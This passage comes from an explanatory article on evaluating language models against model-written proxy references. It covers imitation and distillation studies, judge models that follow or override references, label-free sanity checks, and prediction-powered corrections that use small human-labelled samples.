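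The bias grew with the share of training data that came from a model related to the judge. It was strongest for the smallest student models in each series tested, including one with a billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn mainly features that recur often, such as format. Comparisons based on proxy references usually score small distilled models.

These experiments used judges without references, so they don't measure how much a student gains on ROUGE. That gain may be more direct, since ROUGE counts shared words and doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. An evaluator can avoid obvious cases by choosing a reference model whose outputs none of the candidates trained on. But developers often don't disclose their training data, and those who buy or collect mixed datasets may not know which model wrote every answer.

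### Style without facts

A model trained on a stronger model's answers may sound like the stronger model but still lack much of its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, along with other public ChatGPT answers. They compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's, and also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first to show how much similarity could realistically be expected. The table shows the result after training on 150 million tokens.

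| Likeness to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA | Imitation model | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT closed 77% of the gap in word overlap between LLaMA and the second ChatGPT answer. Most of the gain came early, and overlap was already 40.4 after 20 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

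Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, however, fell after broad imitation. The LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters dropped from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation also did not improve scores on coding or on the exam questions of MMLU. In one printed example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong. An overlap metric would still give the imitation model's answer credit for its structure and technical vocabulary.

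Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short questions and answers similar to Natural Questions, then trained models on those alone. The larger model's accuracy rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT, and the smaller one's rose from 17% to 22%. Imitation can make a model more accurate, as well as more like the model it imitates, when the training data closely match the test.

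The scoring required an exact match with a short answer, so answer format may explain part of both results. Training on conversations encourages longer answers, which would lower the score even if the model knew the fact, while the narrow set specified answers of "just a few words". The lack of progress on MMLU is harder to explain this way, since its questions are multiple choice. So the evidence that broad imitation added little knowledge is stronger than the evidence that it removed any.

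Other results from 2023 were more mixed. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) trained a LLaMA model of the same size on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca instructions. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat text-davinci-003 in 63.1% of comparisons. Its scores improved on three of five other benchmarks, in one case from 28.6 to 36.6, but fell on another from 43.2 to 23.5.

### What newer students learn from their teachers

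Later work on distillation has overturned the broadest version of the 2023 conclusion by showing that small models can learn real abilities from a stronger one. This is especially true of reasoning, though factual knowledge still transfers less reliably. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) cites the small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, which keep much of R1's reasoning ability.

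Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used artificial tasks to separate facts from skills. A "fact" was a random table that assigned a digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorize it. A "skill" was the ability to combine several lookups in a branching order. They gave some teachers extra facts and others the extra skill, then used on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word.

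Students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. Students of the teachers with extra facts answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.5% of problems that required several lookups in sequence. The pattern was the same on real tasks, where distillation raised competition mathematics scores by 6.47 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

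The training objective caused much of the difference. The usual objective, reverse KL, mainly penalizes a student for giving probability to words that are unlikely under its teacher. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, which penalizes the student for giving too little probability to words that are likely under the teacher, much of the factual transfer returned.

A teacher's effect also depends on how much training the student has already had. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall when a one-billion-parameter student trained from scratch. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning but left factual recall lower than ordinary training did. That student had already learned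 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about but only 5% of those it was least confident about, so the teacher could help little with the facts the student had yet to learn. Compared with ordinary training, using the teacher only where it was confident raised average reasoning scores by 71% and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. The difference in recall disappeared after instruction training.

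A distilled candidate's high overlap score may reflect reasoning it has learned as well as its teacher's phrasing. The score is probably most misleading on instructions that depend on less common facts, because a student can learn how its teacher would phrase the answer without learning the fact.

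## Giving the reference to a judge model

An evaluator who distrusts word overlap can have a judge model compare answers with the proxy references instead. The judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree in substance. Many recent benchmarks work this way. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, uses Qwen3-32B as its judge. On 300 answers by GPT-5.2, the judge's verdicts matched human labels 92.67% of the time. The human labellers also saw the references, so this figure is better evidence of how well the judge compares texts than of whether the references are right.

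### The warfarin answers again

A judge prompt can be short:

> Below are a question, a reference answer and a candidate's answer. Does the candidate agree with the reference on what the question asks? Ignore differences in wording, length and order. Accept extra details unless they contradict the reference. Give a one-sentence reason, then reply "agree" or "disagree".

The table applies this prompt to the earlier question, "Is it safe to take ibuprofen while on warfarin?", with the reference "No, taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." It shows the correct verdicts under the prompt's instructions, but a real judge model can make mistakes.

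| Answer | ROUGE-L | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, taking ibuprofen with warfarin lowers the risk of bleeding. | 0.80 | Disagree | It reverses both claims |
| Avoid it: the two drugs together make serious bleeds more likely. | 0.10 | Agree | Same advice, same reason |
| No. | 0.18 | Agree | It answers the question asked |
| No, taking warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. | 0.80 | Agree | The order of the drugs doesn't matter |
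| Open the valve at the side of the radiator. | 0.21 | Disagree | It's about something else |

The verdict on "No." depends on the prompt. An evaluator who wants candidates to give the reason as well has to ask for it.

The judge compares the answers better than ROUGE-L does, but it doesn't correct a wrong reference. If the reference were the dangerous first answer in the table, a judge that followed this prompt would accept that answer and reject all three correct ones.

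### Judges fail on questions they can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge depends on a correct reference. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark, and worked with finance professionals to write 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three raters marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 13% on which the raters reached no consensus or weren't sure.

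MT-Bench already had proxy references written by GPT-4 for its 40 questions, but 15 of those references were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. The researchers corrected the faulty references by hand.

Five of the models then judged 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. They judged with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one that people had written or corrected. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

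| Judge | Answered correctly: none | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

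With two options, a kappa of κ means the judge picked the right answer in roughly (1 + κ)/2 of the pairs. On questions GPT-4o could answer, writing its own reference raised that share from about 89% to 93%. On questions it couldn't answer, the share fell from 65% to 58% with its own reference, while a human reference brought it to about 92%. Most of the kappas on questions a judge got wrong have error ranges of 0.06 to 0.09, so some of the individual drops may be due to chance, but none of the five judges did better with its own reference on those questions.

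Suppose a judge makes the sign error, writes "the area is 0" as its reference, and then has to choose between "3" and "0". It picks "0" because that matches its reference. If the wrong answer in the pair is "6" instead, neither answer matches and the judge picks at random. Let *c* be the share of pairs in which the wrong answer repeats the judge's own mistake. A judge that relied entirely on its faulty reference would pick the right answer in (1 − *c*)/2 of the pairs, which is at most half. GPT-4o's 58% is slightly higher, perhaps because some of the working in its references was still sound. Leaving the reference out doesn't solve the problem, since the judge then has to work out the answer while grading and is likely to make the same mistake.

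An overall average can hide this failure. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so the pairs it judged well outnumber the rest.

Krumdick and colleagues also scored the pairs with overlap metrics, using the human references. ROUGE reached a kappa of 0.26, which corresponds to picking the right answer in about 63% of pairs, and BLEU reached 0.15. ROUGE with a verified reference did about as well as GPT-4o with no reference on questions GPT-4o couldn't answer. All five judges did far better than ROUGE when they had the same references.

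The paper's best-known result is that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge using references it wrote itself. When marking single answers, Qwen2.5-7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, against 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. Qwen had no such advantage when judging pairs, where the F1 scores were 0.85 for Qwen and 0.86 for GPT-4o.

Part of the benefit of human references comes from the test's design, because the raters saw the same references and were told to mark every answer as if the reference were correct. This probably matters less here than it would with unchecked references, since several people had checked these.

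Judges did nearly as well with GPT-4o references that people had confirmed were correct as with human-written ones. Deliberately wrong references made judges reject correct answers, and a slightly wrong reference could do more harm than an unrelated text or no reference at all. An unrelated text is presumably easy to dismiss. Krumdick and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to have people at least check the references, which takes less work than writing them. They also warn that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those from other sources, and the difference was especially large when a judge used its own reference or none.

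These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would answer most of the 200 questions correctly. But the same problem remains for the questions that current judges get wrong, and those are often the ones on which strong candidates differ.

### Unchecked references that helped

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, report gains from references that nobody had checked. GPT-4o wrote the references for 11 weaker judges, all open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges chose the better of two answers in 1,385 pairs from five datasets, and saw each pair in both orders. Accuracy is the share of choices that matched the human raters'. The table gives the average accuracy across the judges for three kinds of prompt. LLMBar and HREF are earlier benchmarks with their own prompts.

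| Prompt | No reference | GPT-4o's reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

How much references help a judge depends partly on the prompt, which a paper's abstract can leave out. Here the same references added about two points with the older prompts and 5.4 with the new one. With the new prompt, the judge is told to check facts against the reference and treat it as an example of a successful answer. The 6.8-point gain that Shi and colleagues highlight compares their prompt with LLMBar's, so some of it comes from better instructions.

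They also tried a prompt that asks which answer is more *similar* to the reference. This is close to what an overlap metric measures, but a model makes the comparison. The 11 judges averaged 77.7% with this prompt, a little below the 79.1% they averaged when asked which answer was better. GPT-4o, a strong judge, scored 84.6% when asked about similarity to its own references, which was lower than both its 87.6% with the "better" prompt and its 86.8% with no reference.

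Weak judges gained most. Mistral 7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen2.5-14B got slightly worse (83.3% to 82.4%).

Shi and colleagues then gave two of the judges references from much smaller models. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets.

| Judge | GPT-4o's reference | Mistral Nemo 12B's | Tulu 2 7B's | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
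| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 71.0% |

In the text, Shi and colleagues compare Llama's 85.0% and 83.4% with a baseline of 80.3%, which makes even the weakest references look useful. The 80.3% is probably an error, because elsewhere in the paper it is the same judge's score on a single dataset. The table gives the baseline as 83.2%, so references from a 7-billion-parameter model raised Llama's score by a negligible 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained about two points whichever model wrote the references.

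References also made the judges agree with each other more often, on 81.4% of choices compared with 76.6%. Some of that increase is real improvement, but judges that share a faulty reference will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reference is right.

The paper also directly compares a judge with ROUGE as training signals. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on answers by DeepSeek-V3, had it write five new answers to each instruction, and trained it to prefer the best of the five to the worst. Picking the best and worst by ROUGE against DeepSeek's answers raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 53.9 to 56.4. The score reached 73.1 when the model itself judged the answers with the same references, and 67.5 when it judged them without references. The methods ranked in nearly the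 same order on a second benchmark and with a Qwen model. Both benchmarks use a GPT-4-series model to grade the answers, which may favour models that learned from a judge's choices.

### Why the results differ

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a model's references help a judge, mostly because they tested different things.

Krumdick and colleagues used hard questions with one right answer, where an error in the reference can reverse the verdict. Many of the pairs that Shi and colleagues used differ instead in how well the answers follow an instruction. In one of their three largest datasets, raters compared summaries written to a particular instruction, and in another they compared an answer that followed the instruction with one that looked attractive but didn't. If the instruction is to list three French cities with their populations, a judge can still tell from a reference with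 one wrong population that a paragraph about Paris is the worse answer. The human labels differ in the same way, since Krumdick and colleagues asked raters whether every part of an answer was correct, while Shi and colleagues mostly used preferences between two answers.

The gap between the judge and the reference model matters too. A judge that writes its own reference adds no new knowledge, whereas GPT-4o's references could supply information that a 7-billion-parameter judge lacked. The findings agree where the set-ups are most similar. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o gained less than one point from its own references. On the dataset of attractive but wrong answers, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% after an expert revised 23 of the 319. Those 23 were chosen because GPT-4o had judged the pairs wrongly, so its score on them could only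 rise. However, three other judges whose errors weren't used in the selection also improved by about two points.

One result fits this explanation less well. With the LLMBar prompt, the 11 judges averaged 73.3% using references they had written themselves and 74.0% using GPT-4o's. References from the stronger model helped very little until the prompt explained how to use them.

The figures from Krumdick and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good a reference has to be. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, it picked the right answer in about 65% of pairs with no reference, 92% with a correct one and 58% with its own faulty one. If a share *r* of another model's references is correct, and its faulty ones do as much damage as GPT-4o's own, references help when

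0.92*r* + 0.58(1 − *r*) > 0.65

which gives *r* > 0.21. So on questions that are beyond the judge, even a fairly unreliable reference is better than none. On questions the judge can answer, it picked the right answer in 89% of pairs unaided and 96% with a correct reference. There is much less to gain, and a faulty reference could cost a lot. A cheap judge with references from a much stronger model is therefore a reasonable design, and a strong judge with references from an older model is a poor one.

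### When the judge overrules the reference

Judge models can rely on a bad reference, but they also ignore references that conflict with what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones in four sets of factual questions. For one question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann (a plausible swap) or Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer (a random swap). Thirteen judges graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false reference. A judge following its instructions would accept whichever answer matched the reference it was given. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with some of the largest drops.

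| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Original reference | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

An accuracy near 50% can come from guessing or from rejecting every answer. When the reference is false, a judge that always rejected both answers would score exactly 50%. It would be right to reject the true answer, which contradicts the reference, and wrong to reject the false one, which matches it. Lee and colleagues found the largest drop on false answers that matched the reference. A judge that ignored the reference and graded only from its own knowledge would score 0%. Llama's 36.2% means that it accepted the true answer, against the reference,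 more than a quarter of the time.

The judge's own knowledge does seem to cause the drop, which nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the reference with an answer the judge believed. The drop was larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which a judge is probably less sure of.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models. That fits the open models they compared by size. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did far better than the standard version. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. On SciQ, its drop after random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although its drop after plausible swaps shrank from 22.0 to 17.8. Stricter instructions reduced the random-swap drop to 34.1.

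The study counts every departure from the reference as an error. This standard is right when people have verified the references, when the facts changed after the judge's training, or when a test deliberately uses invented facts, but not when the references are unchecked proxies. For example, a late-2026 judge that followed text-davinci-002's faulty references in the *Unnatural Instructions* collection would mark down good candidates for correct answers.

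In their tests, Krumdick and colleagues gave GPT-4o a reference that mixed up annuities and IRAs, two American ways of saving for retirement, and told it in the prompt that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o overrode the reference, pointing out the mistake and accepting the correct answer. It did this several times, and none of the other judges did.

Whether a judge should override the reference depends on which model is more likely to be right. Suppose the reference is right on 90% of questions, the judge would be right on 80%, and their errors are independent. On 18% of questions only the reference is right, and on 8% only the judge is. When exactly one is right, it is the reference 69% of the time, so the judge should follow it. If the judge would be right on 95% of questions, the shares become 4.5% and 9.5%, and the judge is right in 68% of the cases where exactly one is right.

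Neither figure is high enough to let the judge decide alone. Silent overrides also mean that some answers are scored against the reference and others on the judge's opinion, and the final score doesn't show which. A simple remedy is to add a third reply option to the prompt, "the reference looks wrong", and have a person read those cases. With the better judge, the team in the opening example would have about 140 conflicts among its 1,000 instructions, which would take about seven hours to read at three minutes each. Errors that the judge and the reference model share would still go undetected, because they cause no conflict.

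### Small models trained to compare

A small model can also act as a judge. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference. A larger model, Nemotron Super, labelled the training set of about a million examples. Eleven people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 97.5% of them.

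The researchers tested it on answers by 36 open models to 15 tasks. Four of the tasks required finding an answer in a passage, and the standard method for these was ROUGE-L. A script first extracted the text after "Final answer:", so ROUGE-L scored only that text. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched the label.

| Task | ROUGE-L | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Small trained model |
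|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD v2 | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| CoQA | 67.0% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 77.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

The small model beat ROUGE-L by 11 to 21 points. It also beat judges about 60 times its size on HotpotQA and SQuAD, but its training data included examples from both. On CoQA and DROP, which were not in its training data, Gemma did better. Nemotron labelled the test answers as well as the training examples, so the small model may have learned some of Nemotron's labelling tendencies. A difference of a point or two therefore means little, but the gap to ROUGE-L is far too large to explain this way.

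On these four tasks, ROUGE-L underrated Gemma 3 4B by 30.8 points, almost entirely because of failed matches, not because the script couldn't find the answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues mainly blame wordy answers. ROUGE-L's errors also changed the ranking of the 36 models. Qwen3 4B rose by an average of seven places, and Qwen3 8B, from the same family, fell by seven.

The trained model takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, so it could grade the team's 4,000 answers in under a quarter of an hour. It probably also has less knowledge that could conflict with the reference than a large judge has. That would help if the references were verified, but it would also make the model less likely to detect errors in faulty ones. All 15 tasks have short answers that are clearly right or wrong, whereas an 80-word explanation of how to bleed a radiator can be partly right, or can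 describe a different method that also works. A team would have to test a small model on such answers before relying on it.

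## Checking a proxy evaluation with human labels

If people mark a small random sample of answers, a team can measure how wrong its proxy scores are and correct them. The team can find some problems before that, using checks that need no human labels.

### Checks that need no labels

In the opening example, two candidates averaged 0.31 and 0.24 on ROUGE-L against proxy references. The team can learn how informative these scores are by running the same script on other texts.

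| What to score | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the prompt | It scores close to the candidates | Repeating the instruction's words earns points |
| One stock answer for every instruction | It scores close to the candidates | Stock phrases and common words earn most of the points |
| A random answer in the right format | It scores close to the candidates | The format or a short list of labels earns most of the points |
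| Each answer against the reference for another instruction | The score hardly falls | The score depends little on the particular request |
| Answers to an altered instruction | They stay closer to the old reference than to the new one | The candidate ignored the change |
| A second answer from the reference model | It scores no higher than the candidates | The references' wording is largely chance, or a candidate imitates them closely |
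| The same answers against another model's references | The candidates change places | The ranking depends on the choice of reference model |

Suppose two candidates score 0.31 and 0.24, while a copy of the prompt scores 0.12, a stock answer 0.15, mismatched pairs 0.16, and a second answer from the reference model 0.40. Both candidates then score well above irrelevant text, and the 0.07 gap between them is more than a quarter of the range from 0.16 to 0.40. If mismatched pairs had scored 0.22, almost all of the weaker candidate's score would have come from length, format and common words. The simplest baselines are worth running even for serious systems, since repeating the question outscored two published systems on ELI5.

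The reference model has to write its second answer with some randomness, because at temperature 0 it would mostly repeat the first. A better answer that is worded differently can score lower, so the second answer's score isn't a ceiling on quality. If the two answers give different dates or doses, at least one is wrong, so the team should read those instructions first.

When an instruction has been altered, scoring the candidate against both the old and new references works better than using only one. In the wedding example, a candidate that ignored the change from a refusal to an acceptance still scored 0.83 against the new reference. If the old reference was that same refusal, the candidate scores 1.00 against it, and the higher score reveals the mistake. A candidate that accepts the invitation in its own words may score low against both references, so the difference between the two scores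 is more informative when averaged over many instructions.

A ranking is more credible if it stays the same when an unrelated model supplies the reference answers. But none of these checks can detect a reference answer that is plausible but wrong if every model repeats it, so people have to read the answers to find such errors.

### Correcting the score with a small human sample

Suppose a judge model compares a candidate's 1,000 answers with proxy references and accepts 71% of the answers. The team draws 100 of the 1,000 answers at random and has people mark each one right or wrong.

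| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Proxy rejects | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

On these 100 answers, the proxy accepted 12 more than people did. The correction assumes that it was too generous by about the same amount on the rest:

corrected estimate = mean proxy score on all items + mean of (human − proxy) on the labelled items

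This gives 0.71 + (0.58 − 0.70) = 0.59, or 59%. Machine-learning researchers call the method *prediction-powered inference*, but it is older than the name. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) equates it with the "difference estimator" of survey statistics.

The estimate is uncertain because different answers could have been drawn. In the form that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, use, its variance is

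Var(proxy) / *N* + Var(human − proxy) / *n*

*N* is the number of items with only a proxy score, and *n* is the number with human labels. Var(proxy) is the variance of the proxy's scores across items, and Var(human − proxy) is the variance of its errors. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Both terms are easy to calculate for accept-or-reject scores. Var(proxy) is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the variance of the errors is the rate of disagreement minus the squared bias, which here is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.166. The total is 0.206/1,000 + 0.166/100 = 0.00186, so the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points. The formula assumes that the labelled items are a separate sample. Here they are among the 1,000, so the exact figure is slightly lower, about 4.2 points.

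The 100 human labels alone would give 58% with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the proxy scores add only a little precision. The larger benefit of the correction is removing the proxy's bias. The raw score of 71% has a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval of about 68% to 74%, while the corrected interval runs from 51% to 67%. Scoring more instructions would narrow the raw interval but would not remove the bias.

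With three raters, as in the earlier estimate, 100 labels per candidate take 15 hours, or 60 hours for the team's four candidates. Marking every answer would take ten times as long.

### How much weight to give the proxy

The same correction can be written as

human mean on the labelled items + *λ* × (proxy mean on all items − proxy mean on the labelled items)

with *λ* = 1. The proxy accepted 70% of the labelled answers and 71% of all answers, so the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, and the human figure of 58% goes up by one point. Written this way, the proxy serves only to adjust for an unlucky draw.

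A poor proxy can make the estimate worse than human labels alone. If its labels differed from the human labels on 30 of the 100 answers, equally often in each direction, the variance of the errors would be 0.30, higher than the human labels' variance of 0.244. Reducing *λ* corrects for this, and *λ* can go down to 0 for a useless proxy. The best value in the example is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 58.7% with a standard error of 3.9 points.

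Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as the number of human labels that would give the same precision:

effective labels = *n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *N* is the total number of items, and *ρ* is the correlation between human and proxy scores on individual items. In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.41, so the 100 labels are as informative as about 157 labels without proxy scores. Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge when *ρ*² is below 0.2, where the proxy scores add almost nothing.

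Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per candidate, with 15 as the minimum. The sample has to be random, and nobody should have used it to tune the judge's prompt, or the judge will look more accurate on the labelled answers than on the rest and the correction will be too small. If the team chooses more items to label after seeing early results, it should switch to a different formula. Most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

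The raters must also be able to reject the reference. In a 2018 question-answering test, the reference answer for when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong. Two systems gave the same answer and scored 1.0 on ROUGE-L. Raters who trusted the reference would have accepted that answer too, so their labels would not have corrected the error.

### High agreement is not a reason to skip the correction

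Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice with two candidates of equal quality. A standard test should find a false difference 5% of the time. On five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, usually described as "almost perfect". On accept-or-reject scores, better agreement lowered the risk, but with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 the test could still find a false difference 37% of the time. This is probably because a judge with a small, consistent bias and little random noise agrees well with people, but the low noise makes the bias look like a real difference.

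In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, a new prompt makes a model write more plainly and raises the true quality of its answers by 1.5 points out of 25. The plainer answers are also shorter, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Its raw scores therefore put the new version 0.08 points behind the old one, even though its agreement with the human labels looked reassuring at 0.83. The corrected estimate, which uses 15 human labels per version, puts the new version 1.43 points ahead.

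### Each candidate needs its own labels

A team may hope to measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to every candidate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that allows this under one condition. Let *q*₁ be the share of right answers the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

corrected estimate = (raw score + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

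In the example, *q*₁ is 55/58 and *q*₀ is 27/42, so the formula gives 60%, close to the earlier result. By the same formula, this judge's raw scores would be too high for candidates whose true accuracy is below about 87% and too low for those above it. A true gap of 10 points between two candidates would shrink to about 6 in the raw scores.

The condition is that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when this condition fails. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but both judge models were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma wrote them than when Qwen did.

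| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

Sharing the error rates gave a worse result than no correction, and the true value fell well outside its error bars. Using separate labels gave the right order but overstated the lead about threefold. When judges are this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a better formula.

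With proxy references, such differences are likely when one candidate was trained on the reference model's outputs and another was not, so the team should label 100 answers from each candidate. If each candidate's score has a standard error of 4.3 points, the difference between two candidates has a standard error of about 6 points, and only a gap of roughly 12 points would be clear. Using the same 100 instructions for both candidates usually reduces this error, since a hard instruction tends to lower both scores.

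### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

The example has only 157 effective labels despite its 1,000 proxy scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many proxy scores it uses.

The theorem assumes that human and proxy scores both mark each answer as either right or wrong, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the method has no extra information about which items the judge gets wrong. The judge is "no more accurate" than the candidate if it agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the candidate gets right. For a candidate that is right 90% of the time, this means agreement on 50% to 90% of its answers. This is a fair comparison of ability only if judging an answer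 is about as hard as producing one.

To prove this, Dorner and colleagues first show that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method is more precise than the correction above with the best *λ*. With unlimited proxy scores, the variance of the corrected estimate is 1 − *ρ*² times that of the human-only estimate, so the share of labels saved can't exceed *ρ*². They then check every possible pattern of judge errors that meets the condition and find that *ρ*² is never above one half.

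Suppose, for example, that the candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right, so the judge must make at least 10 errors. The proxy saves the most labels if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. Even then, only half of the judge's rejections are correct, and *ρ*² is 0.44, so the proxy can save at most 44% of the labels. As the candidate's accuracy approaches 100%, this maximum rises towards 50% but never exceeds it.

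High agreement with people doesn't by itself reduce the number of human labels needed, either. People accept 90% of this candidate's answers, so a judge that accepts every answer agrees with them 90% of the time, but its scores can't be used to identify the wrong answers.

Savings in practice were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for judges such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. The saving exceeded half only when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and it was often far below half on that test. They add that the gain in effective labels rarely exceeded 50% in earlier studies of the correction. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age.

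The theorem's limit doesn't apply to the worked example, because the judge agrees with people on 82% of answers while the candidate gets only about 59% right. Dorner and colleagues give a looser bound for such cases. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many errors as the candidate, the human labels can be worth at most 2/*ε* times their number. Here *ε* is 0.18/0.42, or 0.43, which would allow a factor of 4.7, far above the 1.6 achieved. A strong reference model can therefore save many labels on weak candidates. The limit matters most when evaluators use an older reference model to test a newer candidate, which is also when the references are most likely to be wrong.

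### What the limit means for overlap scores

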